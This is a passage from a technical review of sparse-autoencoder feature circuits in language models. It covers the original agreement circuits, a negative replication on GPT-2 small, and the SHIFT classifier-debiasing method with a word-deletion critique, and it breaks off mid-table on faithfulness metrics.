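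Measurements of the Pythia dictionaries suggest a likely reason. Replacing a single residual-stream activation with its reconstruction, without the error, raised the model's next-token loss by 0.24 to 0.58 nats, depending on the layer. The rise was 0.06 to 0.15 nats for MLP outputs and at most 0.05 for attention outputs. Everything the model computes also passes through the residual stream, so the loss of information in reconstruction recurs at every layer. The readable features alone therefore can't explain the whole behaviour, and the full circuits' good scores depend partly on error vectors that nobody has interpreted.

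The comparison also uses "neuron" unusually broadly, to include single coordinates of the residual stream and of the attention output as well as MLP neurons. There is less reason to expect a residual stream coordinate to have a meaning of its own, because no nonlinear function acts on it separately. A comparison with MLP neurons alone might turn out differently, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that neuron circuits are sparse too.

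The evaluation skips the first third of each model, so in Pythia-70M it starts at layer 2. Early layers mostly process particular words, and the held-out sentences contain different words from those used to find the circuit, so early features would not be expected to carry over. This seems fair, but it leaves part of the mechanism untested. If a model identifies "girls" as plural in its first layers, the faithfulness scores don't measure whether the circuit includes the right features for doing so.

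To measure completeness, the researchers ablated the circuit and calculated the faithfulness of the rest of the model, which would ideally be zero. Ablating only a few feature nodes eliminated the models' performance on the task, even with all the error terms left in place. Doing the same with neurons took hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. This is good evidence that the top features matter causally, but a control set like the one in Li and Subramani's measure of necessity would make it stronger. The control features should have similar activity at the same positions, since nearly all the features in a purely random sample would be off on any given token.

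### What the agreement circuits look like

The circuits that people annotated are much less faithful than readers might expect from the curves. For agreement across a relative clause, as in "The girls that the teacher sees have", Marks and colleagues set the threshold so that faithfulness just exceeded 0.2. This left 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B, each circuit with a faithfulness of 0.21. The annotated circuits therefore account for only about a fifth of the performance, and they include error nodes, which the researchers could label only by position or by the features around them. Gemma's dictionaries also contain features that respond mainly to the marker at the start of a text. These can have large effects on the output, but the researchers couldn't interpret them and excluded them from annotation.

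"Sparse Feature Circuits" describes two pathways in both models. In one, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs in general. In the other, features that detect the boundaries of a relative clause or prepositional phrase help move the subject's number to the end of that clause or phrase, where the model has to choose the verb. Gemma-2-2B also has features that track the number of a noun phrase. One of them stays active throughout a phrase with a plural head noun but turns off on singular phrases inside it. A model needs this distinction to make the verb agree with "the girls" rather than "the teacher".

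This account is plausible and more specific than a list of attention heads would be, but it depends on the researchers' labels for the features and on edge scores that were not tested separately. It would be much more convincing if researchers could correctly predict which sentences the model would get wrong after they cut one pathway.

The same features recur across similar constructions. In both models, the circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase share more than 85% of their features. They overlap less with the circuits for simple agreement and for agreement within a relative clause. It makes sense that a model would handle intervening phrases of different grammatical types in much the same way. But the percentage for Gemma is hard to interpret, because the published relative-clause circuit used a threshold of 0.073 and the prepositional-phrase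 circuit used 0.5. Thresholds that far apart tend to give circuits of different sizes, so the percentage depends on which circuit's total the shared features are divided by.

### Whether people can read the features

Marks and colleagues also had their raters score units from the Pythia-70M circuits on the same 0-to-100 scale as the random units. The circuit units were the 30 with the largest estimated effects on a task, either agreement across a relative clause or a classifier that guesses a person's profession from a biography. For each unit, raters saw the tokens on which it was most active, the tokens whose probability changed most when the researchers ablated it, and example texts. They also wrote a description of the unit.

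| Units | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Top 30 for agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Top 30 for the profession classifier | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Features with a large effect on a task are easier to interpret than random features, while neurons with a large effect are about as hard to interpret as random neurons. This is encouraging for feature circuits, because they consist of high-effect units. The gap between 62.3 and 81.5 may partly reflect how the raters worked. They tended to look for a shared topic, such as politics, and to overlook grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns, which would lower the scores of agreement features in particular. The ratings also measure only whether a unit seems to have a clear meaning, and a rater can be confident about a feature and still label it incorrectly.

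### Circuits for automatically discovered behaviours

Linguists already knew to look for agreement. To find other behaviours, Marks and colleagues built a pipeline that needs almost no human input, following a clustering method that Michaud and colleagues published in 2023. The pipeline runs on Pythia-70M and starts from The Pile, a large collection of English text.

The pipeline first selects tokens that the model predicts correctly with a loss below 0.1 or 0.3 nats, depending on the experiment, which means a probability above about 90% or 74%. It discards any case in which the same pair of tokens occurred earlier in the text, since the model could copy the answer and such cases would otherwise dominate. It then represents each remaining case as a vector and clusters similar vectors. The researchers tried several kinds of vector, including model activations, feature activations, estimated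 indirect effects and the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. Most of these runs used 8,192 cases, but those with parameter gradients used 100,000 and compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers. Finally, the single-input variant of the algorithm finds a circuit for each cluster.

The thousands of resulting clusters, each with its own feature circuit, can be browsed online. Many correspond to a recognisable behaviour. One contains texts where the next token continues a numbered sequence, such as "Step 4" after three earlier steps. Another contains texts where the next word is "to" before a verb, as in "Reader bloggers are asked to".

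The circuits suggest that each of these two clusters combines separate mechanisms, although each looks like a single behaviour. For numbered sequences, some features promote the successor of many different numbers and letters, while others are narrower. One of the narrower features responds when a word that earlier preceded a "3" occurs again, and passes on the 3. Together with the successor features, it leads to a late-layer feature that specifically promotes "4". For "to", one group of features responds to words that an infinitive can immediately follow, as in "They were excited to", and another responds to objects that can come before an infinitive, as in "They asked us to".

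These hypotheses are interesting and easy to miss from the texts alone, but the evidence for them is thinner than for the agreement circuits. Marks and colleagues offer hand-picked examples without faithfulness scores, and they call the evaluation of clusters and their circuits an open problem. Most of the thousands of circuits have no feature labels. When the clustering uses feature activations or effects, the members of a cluster can be expected to share features, because the pipeline grouped them for that reason.

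### Stated limits, and the transcoder alternative

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs dictionaries that take a lot of computation to train. Each model needs this training only once, and published collections such as Gemma Scope make it unnecessary for the models they cover. Anything the dictionaries fail to capture stays uninterpretable, even with better circuit-finding. The researchers also concede that much of their evaluation is qualitative and that a feature's label may vary with the annotator or the task. They consider it hard to judge dictionaries and circuits without a practical task, and the quantitative evidence they cite comes from SHIFT, their procedure for editing a classifier by removing features from its circuit.

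A few months after the preprint, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, proposed a different way of tracing features through MLP layers. Their objection to circuits built on sparse autoencoders is that the gradient through an MLP layer changes with the input. Suppose patching on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. The result doesn't reveal whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over prompts doesn't settle this either, and it hides how much the connection matters on any one of them. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore replace the MLP layer with a transcoder, a wide and sparsely active network that they train to predict the layer's output from its input. The direct contribution of feature $i$ in one transcoder to feature $j$ in a later one,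 at the same token, is then

$$z_i(x) \cdot \left(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j\right)$$

where $z_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on input $x$, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction it writes to the residual stream, and $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the direction that feature $j$ reads. Only the activation depends on the input. If the dot product is 0.5 and the activation is 4, the contribution is 2, and on a prompt where feature $i$ is off it is 0, but the 0.5 stays the same, so researchers can calculate it from the weights without running any text. Connections between tokens don't separate as neatly, because they also depend on how strongly an attention head attends from one token to the other. In a blind comparison on one layer of Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features, so the new features were about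 as readable as the old ones. But a transcoder only approximates the layer it replaces, and a circuit traced through it is true of the original model only as far as that approximation is accurate.

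## The attempt to replicate the method on GPT-2 small

In July 2025 David Udell and colleagues published a negative result on the forum LessWrong, titled *(Not) Explaining GPT-2-Small Forward Passes with Edge-Level Autoencoder Circuits*. They had reimplemented Marks and colleagues' algorithm for the twelve-layer GPT-2 small as a project in SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research. They hoped to explain ordinary predictions fully enough to write the explanation as pseudocode. Failing that, they wanted to show how circuits built from sparse autoencoder features fall short, which is what they reported.

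Udell had noticed that indirect object identification was still the only behaviour on natural text with a concrete explanation, and researchers had explained it without sparse autoencoders. If features were the right units, he thought, researchers ought to be publishing such explanations all the time.

### How the new version scores nodes and edges

The score for a feature with activation $f$ is

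$$n_f = f \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss. For a single next token, this is the negative log-probability of that token. The score therefore matches the original's single-input variant, computed with plain attribution patching, except that the sign is reversed. A feature with activation 4 and gradient −0.3, which scores 1.2 in the original, scores −1.2 in the replication. The sign makes no difference to which nodes are kept, since both methods select by absolute size.

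The missing ten-step average probably matters more. On three of the five prompts in the replication, the model gives its top token a probability of 81% or more, and a single gradient of the loss can badly misestimate a feature's effect when the model is that confident. Suppose the right token has a probability of 95%. One feature raises its logit by 5 relative to all other tokens, and another lowers it by 5. The slope of the loss with respect to this logit is only −0.05, so both features score 0.25 in absolute value. But removing the supporting feature would cut the probability to 11% and raise the loss by 2.1, while removing the opposing one would lower the loss by just 0.05. A slightly stronger opposing feature would rank above the supporting one, although the prediction hardly depends on it. Integrated gradients would largely correct this problem, and the logit difference that Marks and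 colleagues use for paired prompts avoids it altogether.

For an edge from feature $i$ to feature $j$, the article prints

$$f_i \cdot \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial n_{f_i}}$$

and describes it as the contribution of feature $i$ to the loss by way of feature $j$. The formula doesn't compute that. Suppose $f_i$ is 4, each unit of it raises $f_j$ by 2, and each unit of $f_j$ changes the loss by −0.1. The contribution is 4 × 2 × (−0.1) = −0.8. If feature $i$ affects the loss only through feature $j$, the printed formula gives −40, and it would give an even larger number if the effect on the loss were smaller. The subscripts have probably been swapped. The expression

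$$f_i \cdot \frac{\partial n_{f_j}}{\partial f_i}$$

gives −0.8 if the gradient inside $n_{f_j}$ is held constant, and apart from the sign it agrees with the original's edge score. A slip in the article doesn't imply a slip in the code, which is public, but anyone reusing the edge scores should take the definition from there. The researchers also subtract indirect paths from each edge, as the preprint did, including paths that run through both attention and MLP.

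### The sanity check

The team first tried the new method on a prompt that Udell had already studied with a different method. In *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* (Udell, 2024), he put sparse autoencoders on the residual stream only, set features to zero one at a time, and recorded how the features in the next layer changed. This requires a separate run for every feature but no gradient approximation.

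The prompt was "Copyright (C", after which GPT-2 small gives a closing parenthesis a probability of 82.3%. Udell found four chains of features that seemed to keep the same meaning from layer to layer. One was about being inside parentheses, two were about words that begin with C, and one was about acronyms. He also scaled one feature up and down and found that a feature in the next layer responded almost linearly, apart from a single jump. This is mildly encouraging for gradient methods, though he tested only one pair of features.

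With the same residual-stream dictionaries, the gradient method ranked one of the C-word chains first. The researchers found the graph hard to read but counted the result as a pass because both methods had found some of the same structure.

The test was fairly weak because the C-word chains were the least well supported of the four. In 2024 Udell had tested each chain by removing it on a new prompt that suited its apparent meaning. As a control, he removed the same number of features at the same layers, always the first feature in each dictionary. The table shows the change in the probability of the model's top token, in percentage points.

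| Chain | Top token on the new prompt | Chain removed | Control removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parentheses | ")", 42.2% | −42.2 | −3.0 |
| C-words, first chain | "NET", 14.9% | −14.9 | −14.8 |
| C-words, second chain | "NET", 14.9% | −14.9 | −14.9 |
| Acronyms | "DI", 99.9% | −80.7 | −1.5 |

The parentheses and acronym chains clearly matter more than their controls. For the C-words, removing the control lowered the top token's probability as much as removing the chain did. Removing the second C-word chain made some continuations of "C" more likely, such as "rain", which rose by 5.2 points. The first chain did somewhat better on the second most likely token, "iti", which lost 10.4 points against 1.9 for the control. So the sanity check shows that gradients and ablations can agree on a chain, but it's less clear that this chain does what its label suggests. The 2025 article says the ablation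 results became cleaner over a larger set of texts, but gives no figures.

In 2024, Udell had also tried something close to a faithfulness test by zeroing every feature except those in the chains. This wrecked the model's output, and he concluded that the strongest version of his hypothesis, in which the chains are the circuit, had to be false. But zeroing nearly everything is a harsh test. Marks and colleagues instead replaced features with their averages and left the early layers alone.

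Udell had removed the chains on hundreds of random text snippets, where he hoped for no effect but found effects that looked like noise. One commenter on the 2024 article suggested that features interfere with one another because their directions are only approximately orthogonal, and warned that removing many circuits might therefore degrade a model enough to require further training. The 2025 article still had no comments in October 2025.

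### Five prompts and their top features

For the main experiment, the researchers used dictionaries for the attention, MLP and residual-stream outputs. For each prompt, they looked at the feature with the largest score and labelled it by the tokens it promoted most on that prompt. This was sensible because a feature's effect in a particular context may differ from its usual effect.

| Prompt | Model's top token | Label of the top feature | Judged a match |
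|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")", 82% | Closing parentheses; forms of "be" | Yes |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan", 81% | Various Michael last names | No |
| Make America Great | "Again", 95% | Capitalized transition words | No |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question", 6% | Question | Yes |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello", 9% | Code | No |

The researchers counted two of the five features as correctly indicating the next token, which seems a little strict. "Again" is a capitalised transition word when it starts a sentence, and a feature for the surnames of people called Michael is clearly related to "Jordan". Only "Code" seems unrelated to its answer, though a programmer might think of the customary first program, which prints "hello".

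The two matches didn't explain much either. For each, the researchers followed the strongest edge from each of three preceding sublayers. For the closing-parenthesis feature, these edges led back to two features they couldn't interpret and one that seemed to represent casual exclamations. For the question feature, they led back to the same casual-exclamation feature, one of the same unclear features, and a different unclear one. The two prompts therefore shared two of their three strongest upstream nodes, despite having almost nothing in common.

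This overlap suggests that the method picked up features that are active on all sorts of text. With single prompts, a feature that is always strongly active can get a high score even if it has no specific connection to the answer. Paired prompts, such as "Copyright (C" and a similar prompt without the opening parenthesis, would have removed many of these features. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell whether the dictionaries lack useful upstream features or the scores favoured generic ones.

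The prompts are also an odd choice for finding an algorithm. Three are quotations or slogans, and the basketball prompt asks for a well-known fact. A model might complete these from memory, which may involve few intermediate steps. A general dictionary may also lack a feature as narrow as the last word of one slogan. Subject-verb agreement is a better candidate for pseudocode, because the model has to apply the same rule to many different words.

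### Whether a poor final node discredits the graph

Udell and colleagues argue that each node and edge in a circuit should add something to the explanation as one works back from the output. They emphasize the final nodes, arguing that if those don't explain the output, this "screens off" the rest of the graph, meaning nothing further upstream can explain it either.

The argument works for a simple chain. If A affects the output only through B, and B's role makes no sense, then understanding A won't help much. But a logit is a sum over many features. Leaving out constants, the logit of token $t$ is

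$$\ell_t = \frac{1}{s}\left(\sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{w}_t \cdot \mathbf{v}_i) + \mathbf{w}_t \cdot \boldsymbol{\epsilon}\right)$$

where the $f_i$ are feature activations in the last residual stream, $\mathbf{v}_i$ are their directions, $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is the error term, $\mathbf{w}_t$ is the direction that the model reads for token $t$, and $s$ is the divisor from the final normalisation. A feature can have the largest single effect on this sum and still account for only a small part of it.

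For the basketball prompt, the model's other guesses included "Carter" at 4%, "Kidd" at 3% and "Malone" at 1%, all surnames of well-known basketball players not called Michael. So the model was apparently combining two pieces of information: the next word is a surname that goes with Michael, and the person plays basketball. A feature for Michael surnames supplies the first. The basketball information might come from other features, perhaps the second or third on the list, but the article shows only the top one for each prompt.

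The model gives "Jordan" a probability of 81% and "Carter" 4%, so the logit of "Jordan" is about 3 higher. Suppose the Michael feature raises the logit of "Jordan" by 4 and that of "Carter" by 3, and two basketball features each raise "Jordan" by 1 more than "Carter". The Michael feature might well have the largest score, but it would account for only a third of the lead. Anyone who looked at it alone would miss most of why the model ranked "Jordan" above "Carter", even though the graph included the basketball features.

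The argument would be better if it applied to all the final nodes together. If the whole set, including the error term, made no sense, the graph would fail as an explanation, because everything upstream has to act through those nodes. The researchers would need to show how much of the logit their readable features jointly account for. Their complaint about the upstream nodes is stronger as it stands, since it concerns two cases where the last step made sense but the earlier steps didn't. But two cases are very few, and the edges are the least tested part of the original method.

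### Comparison with the original

The replication changed a lot at once:

| | Marks and colleagues | Udell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B | GPT-2 small |
| Dictionaries | Attention, MLP and residual stream, plus embeddings for Pythia | Attention, MLP and residual stream |
| Nodes | Features and error terms | Features |
| Inputs | Many pairs, or many single texts, with scores averaged | Five single prompts, each with its own graph |
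| Metric | Log-probability difference for pairs, negative log-probability for single texts | Cross-entropy loss |
| Gradient | Average over ten steps | One gradient |
| Selection | All nodes above a fixed threshold | Largest nodes in each sublayer |
| Measure of success | Faithfulness and completeness, plus human ratings of features | Whether the researchers could read an explanation from the graph |

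Several of these changes could make a graph harder to interpret. A graph computed from a single prompt can include effects peculiar to that prompt, which averaging over examples helps to remove. Taking the largest nodes from every sublayer guarantees that each sublayer appears in the graph even if it contributes little to the prediction. The article also defines nodes only for features, whereas Marks and colleagues found that their circuits depended heavily on error terms in the residual stream. If errors carry much of the effect in GPT-2 small as well, a graph of features will look incomplete however well the method ranks them.

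The replication lacked an important check, a positive control. The researchers could have run their code on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and compared the result with the published circuit. If they had recovered the number-detecting features there and then failed on GPT-2 small, a fault in the implementation would be much less likely. The "Copyright (C" check tests only whether the new method agrees with Udell's earlier one, on one prompt and with just the residual-stream dictionaries.

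Because the model and implementation were new, this was a replication rather than a reproduction, and it bears mainly on the claim that a circuit explains the behaviour. The researchers report no faithfulness score, so their results can't contradict the original scores. They say that removing a chain with a clear meaning has sensible effects on the logits, and they don't deny that features matter causally. They also say that graphs often contain an informative node, such as one showing that a particular attention layer mattered. They didn't set out to test whether circuits recur, and the repeated upstream nodes suggest poor specificity more than a shared mechanism.

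The two papers also had different standards for an explanation. The agreement circuits that Marks and colleagues annotated had a faithfulness of 0.21 and would presumably have failed Udell's pseudocode test as well. The negative result is therefore compatible with the original numbers. It is still useful evidence about how the method performs on a prompt chosen without preparing a dataset around it, which is how a tool for explaining unexpected behaviour would often have to work.

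### Cross-layer dictionaries as the proposed remedy

Based on their result, Udell and colleagues think that ordinary sparse autoencoders give only local approximations of what the model represents at each point, and that researchers can't string these together into a full explanation. They believe that dictionaries spanning several layers are probably necessary, mainly because Anthropic had by then published circuits made with cross-layer transcoders. These included one for how its model Claude adds two-digit numbers, which Udell and colleagues considered a full explanation.

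The comparison can't support that conclusion by itself. Anthropic's example used a different model and a different task, and addition has a known algorithm that researchers can look for. Cross-layer transcoders also differ from sparse autoencoders because they write to several layers and because they replace the MLP computation, as the single-layer transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues did. The improvement might come from either change, or from differences in the models and the amount of manual analysis.

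Some evidence also suggests that ordinary sparse autoencoders can do better when features are chosen differently. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes circuits built only from residual-stream autoencoders, placed at intervals through a much larger model. Its method chooses features by optimising a mask over them, which worked significantly better than thresholding attribution patching or integrated gradients scores. One of its circuits reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. A faithful circuit isn't necessarily explanatory, so this doesn't refute Udell and colleagues, but it does suggest that some of their trouble could have come from how they selected features and not from the dictionaries.

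The obvious experiment would be to build three graphs for each of the five prompts in GPT-2 small, one with sparse autoencoders, one with single-layer transcoders and one with cross-layer transcoders, and have people try to explain the prediction from each graph without knowing which method produced it. Udell and colleagues ran neither kind of transcoder on their prompts. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used cross-layer transcoders in GPT-2 small, but on a different task whose mechanism was already well understood.

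## Editing a classifier with feature circuits, and the word-deletion test

Udell and colleagues judged a feature circuit by whether they could read an explanation from it. Marks and colleagues had also offered the more practical standard of whether someone could use the circuit to change the model's behaviour as intended. They demonstrated this with SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), which removes an unwanted influence from a classifier. SHIFT was the main practical use anyone offered for feature circuits in 2024.

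### How SHIFT works

A classifier can learn the wrong thing when two signals always occur together in its training data. If every nurse in the data is a woman and every professor is a man, a classifier that only detects gender will label every training example correctly. Most remedies need some labelled examples that don't fit this pattern, such as male nurses. SHIFT is for cases where nobody has such examples. Marks and colleagues were thinking partly of AI systems that learn from human feedback, where the overseer's approval and good behaviour may predict the reward equally well.

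The user first computes a feature circuit for the classifier's accuracy on its training data, using the single-input variant of the method. A person then judges whether each feature in the circuit is relevant to the task by looking at the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes. The user sets the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs. The user can then retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still at zero, which can repair damage to the intended signal.

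SHIFT uses only a list of features with large effects, so its success can support the nodes of a feature circuit but not the edges between them.

### Nurses and professors

The test used Bias in Bios, a 2019 collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on an ambiguous set that contained only male professors and female nurses. They tested it on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

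The classifier was a linear probe, which averaged the model's residual stream activations at one layer over all the tokens of a biography and computed a weighted sum of the result. For Pythia-70M the researchers used layer 4, the second-to-last. For Gemma-2-2B, probes at many layers did equally well on the ambiguous data, so they chose layer 22, where the biased probe did worst on the balanced set and left the most room for improvement.

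The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit irrelevant, and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit. One rejected feature responded to female-related words in women's biographies and promoted words like "husband" and "née". They kept a feature that responded to "RN" and "nurse".

They compared SHIFT with several alternatives. Concept bottleneck probing trains a probe only on each biography's similarity to 20 task-related keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". The "feature skyline" uses labels from the balanced set instead of a human judge, and ablates the 55 or 43 circuit features with the largest effects on gender accuracy. The "neuron skyline" does the same with neurons, and the oracle is a probe trained on balanced data. Each cell below gives three percentages on the balanced set: accuracy for profession, accuracy for profession in the worst of the four groups, and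 agreement with gender (ideally 50).

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 61.9 / 24.4 / 87.4 | 67.7 / 18.2 / 81.9 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 / 24.4 / 87.5 | 67.3 / 18.0 / 82.3 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 / 67.7 / 60.1 | 90.2 / 86.7 / 50.1 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 / 41.5 / 73.2 | 65.1 / 5.6 / 84.3 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 / 62.9 / 54.3 | 80.8 / 56.7 / 53.7 |
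| SHIFT | 88.5 / 76.0 / 54.0 | 76.0 / 50.0 / 51.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 / 89.0 / 52.0 | 95.0 / 92.9 / 52.4 |
| Oracle | 93.0 / 91.9 / 49.4 | 95.0 / 93.1 / 50.6 |

The first row implies that the original Pythia probe got about 99% of male professors and female nurses right, but only about 25% of female professors and male nurses. SHIFT with retraining nearly matched the oracle in both models. That is impressive because gender still predicted every label in the retraining data, so the new probe could easily have learned to use any gender information that the ablation missed.

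The controls are less convincing. Most random features are inactive, so they make a weak control. The researchers rejected 82% of the circuit in Pythia and 93% in Gemma, but the table has no row for ablating all of it, so it's unclear how much the human judgement added. The researchers also knew that gender was the confound, because they had built the dataset around it, so the experiment doesn't test whether an annotator would notice a confound that nobody suspected.

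### Deleting the words instead

In a 2025 Alignment Forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, Tim Hua re-examined the Pythia experiment. He split the 55 rejected features into the 10 from the embedding dictionary and the 45 from later in the model, and ablated each group separately. As a baseline that used no features, he deleted pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered honorifics from the biographies and trained a new probe on the ambiguous set.

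| Change | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 76% |
| Only the 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the 45 other features | 84% | 58.5% |
| Gendered words deleted, new probe at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Gendered words deleted, new probe at layer 4 | 86.5% | not given |

An embedding feature depends only on the token, because no layer has added context yet. Setting such a feature to zero is therefore close to editing particular words wherever they occur. Zeroing ten of these features did nearly as well as zeroing the full set, and better than zeroing the other 45 together.

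The word-deletion result at layer 1 should be compared with SHIFT after retraining, since both involve training a probe on altered inputs. Word deletion scored 93.7% overall and 89.2% in the worst group, almost the same as SHIFT's 93.1% and 89.0%. At layer 4, where Marks and colleagues placed their probe, word deletion reached only 86.5%. Hua doesn't explain why he chose layer 1. If he chose it by looking at the balanced set, he used information that SHIFT doesn't use on Pythia. The lower result at layer 4 might come from gender cues that his deletions left in place, such as first names and words like "mother", but he didn't test this.

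He also showed that the task hardly needs a language model. Suppose a probe with weights $\mathbf{w}$ and offset $b$ reads the average of a biography's $n$ token embeddings $\mathbf{e}_t$. Its score is

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{e}_t\right) + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{e}_t + b$$

so every word contributes a fixed amount, whatever the words around it. Say that positive scores mean "nurse", that each "he" contributes −3 and each "patients" +2, and that nothing else counts. A male nurse's biography with four uses of "he" and three of "patients" sums to −6, and the probe calls him a professor. With "he" deleted, the sum is +6. Using the embeddings of a different model, Hua trained such a probe on the ambiguous set without gendered words and got 92.7%, compared with 89% for an oracle probe. (Pythia's own embeddings worked less well.)

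### Why this is not a failed reproduction

Later tests reproduced the original numbers. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, had already repeated the Pythia edit and got 88% with features from the embeddings and layers 0 to 4, 86% with the embeddings alone and 84% without the embeddings. Two of them, Rager and Marks, had worked on the original, so this wasn't an independent check, but Hua's figures agree. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) lists 88.5, 54.0 and 76.0 for SHIFT with a general-purpose dictionary. These match the original exactly and may come from its table.

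The causal claim also holds, since ablating the chosen features does remove most of the probe's dependence on gender. But a dictionary containing only detectors for particular words could have passed this test, so passing it is little evidence that sparse autoencoders find anything more abstract. Hua concluded that SHIFT may be a good method but that Bias in Bios is too simple to show it.

In a reply under the post, a commenter who appears to be Samuel Marks accepts the main criticism. The commenter says a practical test can show whether a method works as intended and whether it beats simpler ones. SHIFT did work as intended, although it could have failed if the ablations had left enough gender information for the probe to relearn the bias. But the commenter agrees that word deletion refutes the claim that SHIFT beats simpler methods.

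The commenter doubts the obvious defence of SHIFT, which is that word deletion will fail on harder tasks while there is no reason to expect SHIFT to. If SHIFT succeeded here only because it in effect deleted gendered words, it might fail wherever deletion fails. The commenter counts the results without embedding features as "very weak evidence" that SHIFT would work more generally. These include all the Gemma results, because Marks and colleagues used no embedding dictionary for that model. I would also give these results little weight, since features in later layers can respond to single words too.

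The commenter also notes that SHIFT can expose a confound nobody has noticed, whereas word deletion requires knowing which words to delete.

### Harder tests

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic test of dictionaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces the human judge, and the score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{features ablated}) - \text{acc}(\text{biased probe})}{\text{acc}(\text{oracle}) - \text{acc}(\text{biased probe})}$$

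The oracle here is a probe trained on the intended label. By this measure, the original edits, without retraining, score 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma.

When the dictionary is at the same layer as the probe's input, scoring a feature doesn't require tracing its effect through the model. The score is the dot product of the feature's direction with the probe's weights, times the difference in the feature's average activation between the two classes. If the dot product is 0.5 and the feature averages 3 on women's biographies and 1 on men's, the score is 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1. Karvonen and colleagues reached 90% with a single dictionary of this kind at layer 4 of Pythia, compared with 88% for 16 older dictionaries spread through the model. Their dictionary used the newer TopK design, which keeps only a fixed number of features active. The result suggests that SHIFT can work without embedding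 features and that this task doesn't need a circuit.

They added a second pair of professions and averaged results over the pairs. The table shows the best accuracy any of their dictionaries achieved, so it is optimistic.

| Model and professions | Signal to keep | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor and nurse | Profession | 72% | 91% |
| Pythia-70M, architect and journalist | Profession | 63% | 88% |
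| Gemma-2-2B, professor and nurse | Gender | 64% | 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect and journalist | Gender | 69% | 94% |

The task is reversed in the Gemma rows because those probes relied mainly on profession, so there was little gender bias to remove. With a large batch size in training, the probe barely used gender. Marks and colleagues had found a strong gender bias in the same model at a different layer, so how much bias there is for SHIFT to remove depends a good deal on how researchers train the probe.

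Karvonen and colleagues also used Amazon reviews, where the two signals are product category and whether the review is positive. They report that the differences between dictionary types carried over to this task in Gemma-2-2B. Sentiment is harder than gender to remove by deleting a short list of words, and the commenter on Hua's post suggested using this task to compare SHIFT with word deletion directly. Karvonen and colleagues didn't include a word-deletion baseline, so their results don't show whether SHIFT does better.

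Results on a companion score of theirs also call for caution, because they show that edits can be selective even when the features mean nothing. The score measures specificity by ablating the features for one class and checking whether this harms that class's probe more than the others. Without the language-model judge, an untrained dictionary with random weights did relatively well on Gemma-2-2B. The researchers attribute this to its roughly 9,000 simultaneously active features, far more than the 2,304 dimensions of the activation.

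The spurious-correlation test in SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark for sparse autoencoders, is based on this work. According to *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the test selects features by their effect on a probe trained to predict gender. This makes it fast and repeatable, but it requires the gender labels that SHIFT was supposed to do without. Hua counts SAEBench and work by Casademunt and colleagues (2025) among the promising follow-ups on more complex data, though he still considers their settings fairly artificial. He would rather see SHIFT improve a deception detector or make a reward model favour correct answers over flattering ones, since deleting a list of words would not obviously solve either problem.

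*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) tests whether ablating features in the larger Gemma-2-9B can reduce demographic bias while the model can still recognise demographics. Ablating features chosen by attribution reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions and preserved the model's accuracy at recognising names. For bias about education, ablating features chosen by correlation worked better, and ablating the attribution features increased overall bias. A large attribution score therefore doesn't guarantee that removing the feature will have the intended effect.

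## How metrics and dictionaries change the circuit that is found

Two teams can publish different circuits for the same behaviour in the same model without disagreeing about how the model works. They may have scored their circuits differently, or their dictionaries may contain different features. Anyone who repeats a feature-circuit study needs to rule out both explanations before treating a different circuit as evidence against the original.

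### Faithfulness under different ablations

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested how much a circuit's faithfulness score depends on the way researchers ablate the rest of the model. It studied circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers. Even for these, researchers must choose whether to ablate whole nodes or single edges, what to insert in place of the original activations, and whether to treat token positions separately. The paper compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same set of choices.

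Miller and colleagues' main example was the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had measured this circuit's faithfulness at 87% by mean-ablating nodes separately at each token position. Miller and colleagues changed these and other details of the method.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
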